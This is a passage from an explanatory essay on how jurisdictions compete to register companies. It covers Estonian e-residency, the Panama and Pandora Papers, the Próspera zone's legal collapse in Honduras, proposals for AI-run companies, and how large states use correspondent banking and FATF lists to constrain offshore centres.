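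Estonia can know who an e-residency applicant is without knowing whether she has a criminal record. In 2020 the National Audit Office of Estonia checked Finland's criminal records and found 48 Finnish e-residents who had a criminal penalty in force when they applied. A quarter of them were serving prison sentences (*Foreigners with a valid criminal penalty and business ban have become e-Residents*, 2020). Estonia can't make such checks for most countries, because they don't share criminal records for this purpose. Two North Koreans living in the EU also became e-residents, according to bne IntelliNews' *Council of Europe harshly criticises Estonian e-residency programme*.

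Estonia has since become stricter. It refused 10.9 percent of applications in 2024, up from 2 percent in 2018, and canceled 227 cards after automated checks of existing holders, up from 29 in 2020.

The Ministry of Finance describes a sales-tax fraud that cost EU governments an estimated €297 million. The organizers moved money through 11 Estonian shell companies involving 13 e-residents. But e-residents' companies don't seem unusually prone to abuse. Between 2020 and 2024, 2.3 percent of them appeared in reports to Estonia's financial intelligence unit, compared with 3.1 percent of companies linked to other foreigners. Background checks on e-residents may explain the difference, since other foreigners can form a company through a notary without the same checks. E-residents' companies may also do more of their business where Estonian banks can't see it.

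Estonia rarely prosecutes this kind of abuse. Only one of its 31 final money-laundering judgments in those years involved an e-resident's company, and that e-resident lived in Estonia. Yet nearly a quarter of the substantive money-laundering reports from foreign authorities concerned e-residents or their companies. Estonian prosecutors generally leave such cases to the country where the suspect and the evidence are.

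The e-residency card doesn't guarantee a bank account, because a bank also wants to know what the company does. Estonia at first required e-residents to have a connection to the country, but dropped this in 2016 to attract more applicants and process applications faster. Banks told the auditors that it was harder to be sure a customer without such a connection would use the account lawfully. By the time of the Ministry of Finance's survey, 43 percent of credit institutions were applying stricter checks to e-residents than to ordinary customers. The three in Ohio could get an Estonian company fairly easily, but if they ran it from Ohio, they would still owe US tax and might not find an Estonian bank willing to serve them.

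### What the offshore leaks showed

Offshore centers such as Panama and the British Virgin Islands register companies for people who do business elsewhere. In 2016 the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists reported on the Panama Papers, 11.5 million leaked documents from the Panamanian law firm Mossack Fonseca. The firm had set up roughly 214,000 companies and other entities, and more than 14,000 banks, lawyers and other intermediaries had sent it clients. The firm often knew the intermediary but not the company's owner. Two months after it learned of the leak, it still couldn't identify the owners of more than 70 percent of its 28,500 active companies in the British Virgin Islands.

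Mossack Fonseca, the source of the Panama Papers leak, closed in 2018. The Pandora Papers, a 2021 leak from 14 firms that provide offshore companies and trusts, showed that some of its clients had moved their companies to rival firms. They also showed wealthy foreigners using American trusts, including 81 in South Dakota. Neither leak was a random sample, and owning an offshore company is usually lawful, so the leaks can't be used to estimate what share of offshore companies hide a crime.

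Economists have tested whether later transparency rules reduced the use of offshore centers, mostly by tracking bank deposits. Johannesen and Zucman (2014), in *The End of Bank Secrecy?*, studied agreements under which tax havens promised to give other countries account information on request. Depositors mostly moved their money to havens that had no agreement with their home country. More than 100 countries now exchange this information automatically every year, which has worked better. Casi, Spengel and Stage (2020), in *Cross-border tax evasion after the common reporting standard*, estimated that automatic exchange cut deposits in offshore centers by more than a tenth. They also found signs that some of the money moved to the United States, which hasn't joined.

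These studies are about people hiding money from tax authorities. Someone who wants to hide who runs a company may respond differently. Findley and colleagues emailed company-formation firms in 2020 and 2021 and found no sign that anonymous companies had become harder to get.

### Próspera

Próspera, a privately run zone on the Honduran island of Roatán, offered businesses low taxes and a choice of which set of regulations to follow, as well as a place to register. Honduras's Supreme Court struck down the first law allowing such zones. A new version survived in 2013, after lawmakers had amended the constitution and four new justices had joined the court, according to The Intercept (2024). The zones gained control over taxes, customs, labor rules, courts and policing, according to PeaceLink's *Torna l'offensiva per privatizzare intere porzioni del Paese*, an Italian article opposed to them.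 Libre Mercado's *Honduras, contra las cuerdas por violar la promesa de autonomía* (2025), which sympathizes with the investors, gives Próspera's tax rates as 1 percent on company profits and 5 percent on personal income.

This suits customers willing to travel. La diaria's *Próspera* reports that, according to the zone, the American entrepreneur Bryan Johnson received a gene therapy there in 2024. Moving would do little for the Ohio group, which sells its advice to people at home.

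The investors also depended on Honduras keeping its promises. Xiomara Castro became president in 2022, and Congress repealed the zone law that April. On September 20, 2024, the Supreme Court declared the whole framework unconstitutional and void from the start. A month later, police and Roatán municipal officials went to close a Texas outsourcing firm with 37 Honduran employees in the zone. The mayor said the firm had no local permit and had paid no local taxes, while Próspera replied that the zone's rules applied instead, according to La Prensa's *Próspera denuncia ataque ilegal contra empresa extranjera que opera bajo régimen Zede*.

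Próspera's investors have taken Honduras to the International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes (ICSID), part of the World Bank Group. Reuters' *Honduras moves to exit World Bank arbitration body* (2024) put their claim at close to $10.8 billion. In their full written case, which ICSID published in January 2026, they ask for $1.63 billion, according to Law360's *Island City Investors Want Honduras To 'See Reason' Or Pay $1.63 Billion* (2026). Many reports still repeat the older figure. Honduras left ICSID in August 2024, but the cases against it continued, according to La Prensa's *Conciliación, una opción para Honduras ante las demandas millonarias en el Ciadi* (2026). In May 2026, the tribunal was still inviting outside groups to apply to make submissions, according to ICSID's *Procedural Order No 7* (2026).

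Nasry Asfura, whose National Party had created the zones, won the presidency in November 2025. He signed the ICSID treaty again in March 2026 to reassure investors, but his government hasn't restored the zones. On September 21 the state's lawyers filed a criminal complaint accusing two men connected with Próspera of treason and usurping public functions. El Heraldo's *Próspera propone diálogo con instituciones hondureñas tras denuncia de la PGR* (2026) reports that one had allegedly just sworn in the other as the zone's "civil prosecutor." Roger Stone, an ally of President Trump who supports the zone, writes in Stone Cold Truth's *Próspera Under Attack* that Roatán has also declared 267 of the zone's businesses illegal.

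Companies in the zone still operate, but without the rules that attracted them, according to La Prensa's *El futuro de las Zedes sigue pendiente de una solución legal*. They keep the ordinary protection of private property. A wealthy investor can spend years seeking compensation for the loss of those rules, but a three-person company would probably have to accept Honduran law or leave.

### Offers to AI-run companies

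Próspera now also advertises to AI agents. Its *A jurisdiction for AI agents* promises "legal personality, not personhood," beginning with company formation. An agent would act through a company formed in the zone. A bank or foreign court might not recognize that company, because Honduras's highest court has ruled that the zone had no legal basis.

On May 29, 2026, Argentina's national government sent Congress a bill to create "automated companies," which President Javier Milei promoted as "non-human corporations." But each company would need a human administrator to oversee its operations and would be liable for harm its AI caused, according to CNA's *Argentina's plan for AI-run companies can't avoid humans*. The Next Web's *Argentina's AI-run companies plan still can't do without humans* (2026) adds that human shareholders would be optional. Delaware's draft, by contrast, requires an AIC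 to have an owner and an AI agent as its manager.

ACAMS Today, a magazine for anti-money-laundering specialists, warns that secrecy jurisdictions in need of cash may let AI agents form companies without any official name or address. It gives no example of a jurisdiction that has done so, and such a company would still need someone willing to do business with it.

### How larger states respond

Large states can't repeal another country's company law, but they can make its companies less useful. Their strongest tool is correspondent banking. A small bank in Belize has no direct access to the American payment system, so it sends its customers' dollar payments through an account at a New York bank. If the New York bank closes that account, all of the Belizean bank's customers, even the honest ones, may lose the ability to pay in dollars. The New York bank has the same reason to close the account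 as a bank has to drop a $200 customer.

In February 2018, FinCEN proposed cutting off ABLV, one of Latvia's largest banks, from American correspondent accounts because of money laundering. Depositors rushed to withdraw their money, and within two weeks ABLV's shareholders voted to close it. Latvia had long profited from foreign shell companies' deposits, but that year it barred its banks from serving many of them.

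FATF puts pressure on whole countries by keeping a short blacklist of countries that others should treat as high-risk and a longer "gray list" of those it monitors closely. Kida and Paetzold (2021), in *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, estimated for the International Monetary Fund that money flowing into a gray-listed country fell by an average of 7.6 percent of its GDP. Gray-listing may not have caused the whole drop, because countries with weak controls often have other problems that put investors off.

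The EU keeps a list of tax havens. To stay off it, the British Virgin Islands, the Cayman Islands, Jersey and others began in 2019 to require companies in certain businesses to have adequate staff, offices and spending locally. If this costs a company $80,000 a year and moving saves it tax worth 20 percent of its profits, it must earn $400,000 a year to break even. AI agents could do the local employees' work but wouldn't count as staff, so the rule favors companies with enough profit to pay for people they may not need.

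Governments can also put pressure on the firms that sell companies, because these firms have offices and licenses to lose. This is hard to do through the courts. In 2024 a Panamanian judge acquitted Mossack Fonseca's founders of money laundering, partly because of problems with the evidence. Another difficulty is that the firms may report few suspicions. In Estonia, only 4 percent of company service providers reported any between 2020 and 2024, and the Ministry of Finance still considers their checks weak.

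### Fees and market access

LoPucki expects states that compete for registration fees to end up with no meaningful rules. Changes to minimum capital rules after the Centros ruling support his view. *Where do firms incorporate?* (Becht, Mayer and Wagner, 2008) found that more than 67,000 private companies from other EU countries registered in Britain between 2003 and 2006. Several governments then cut their own capital requirements, and Germany introduced a type of company that needs only one euro of capital. Estonia also stopped requiring e-residents to have a connection to the country.

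But competition hasn't lowered every standard. Estonia later refused more applicants, even though each one accepted might bring in fees and taxes. In the Global Shell Games experiment, firms in tax havens were stricter about identity documents than firms in rich countries. Estonia feared for its reputation and the havens feared FATF's blacklist, so both results fit the rival prediction that states with large markets set the standard.

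The United States can threaten a Latvian bank with the loss of dollar payments, but no country can credibly do the same to the United States. It has stayed out of the automatic exchange of account information and exempted its own companies from its ownership register. A group looking for secrecy may therefore do better in an American state than on a Caribbean island. Competition between jurisdictions seems to lower standards mainly where powerful countries don't object, as with minimum capital requirements, or where a powerful country is itself competing.

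Moving abroad gives the three people in Ohio little protection. This supports the view that a human must always be legally responsible, at least when a group's members or customers live where courts can enforce the rules. Hiring local staff and spending years in arbitration are also expensive, which supports the view that the legal requirements burden groups with few resources. The first conclusion would change if an AI-run company registered abroad sold medical advice in Ohio for several years and kept its bank account, and regulators could not find anyone to hold responsible.
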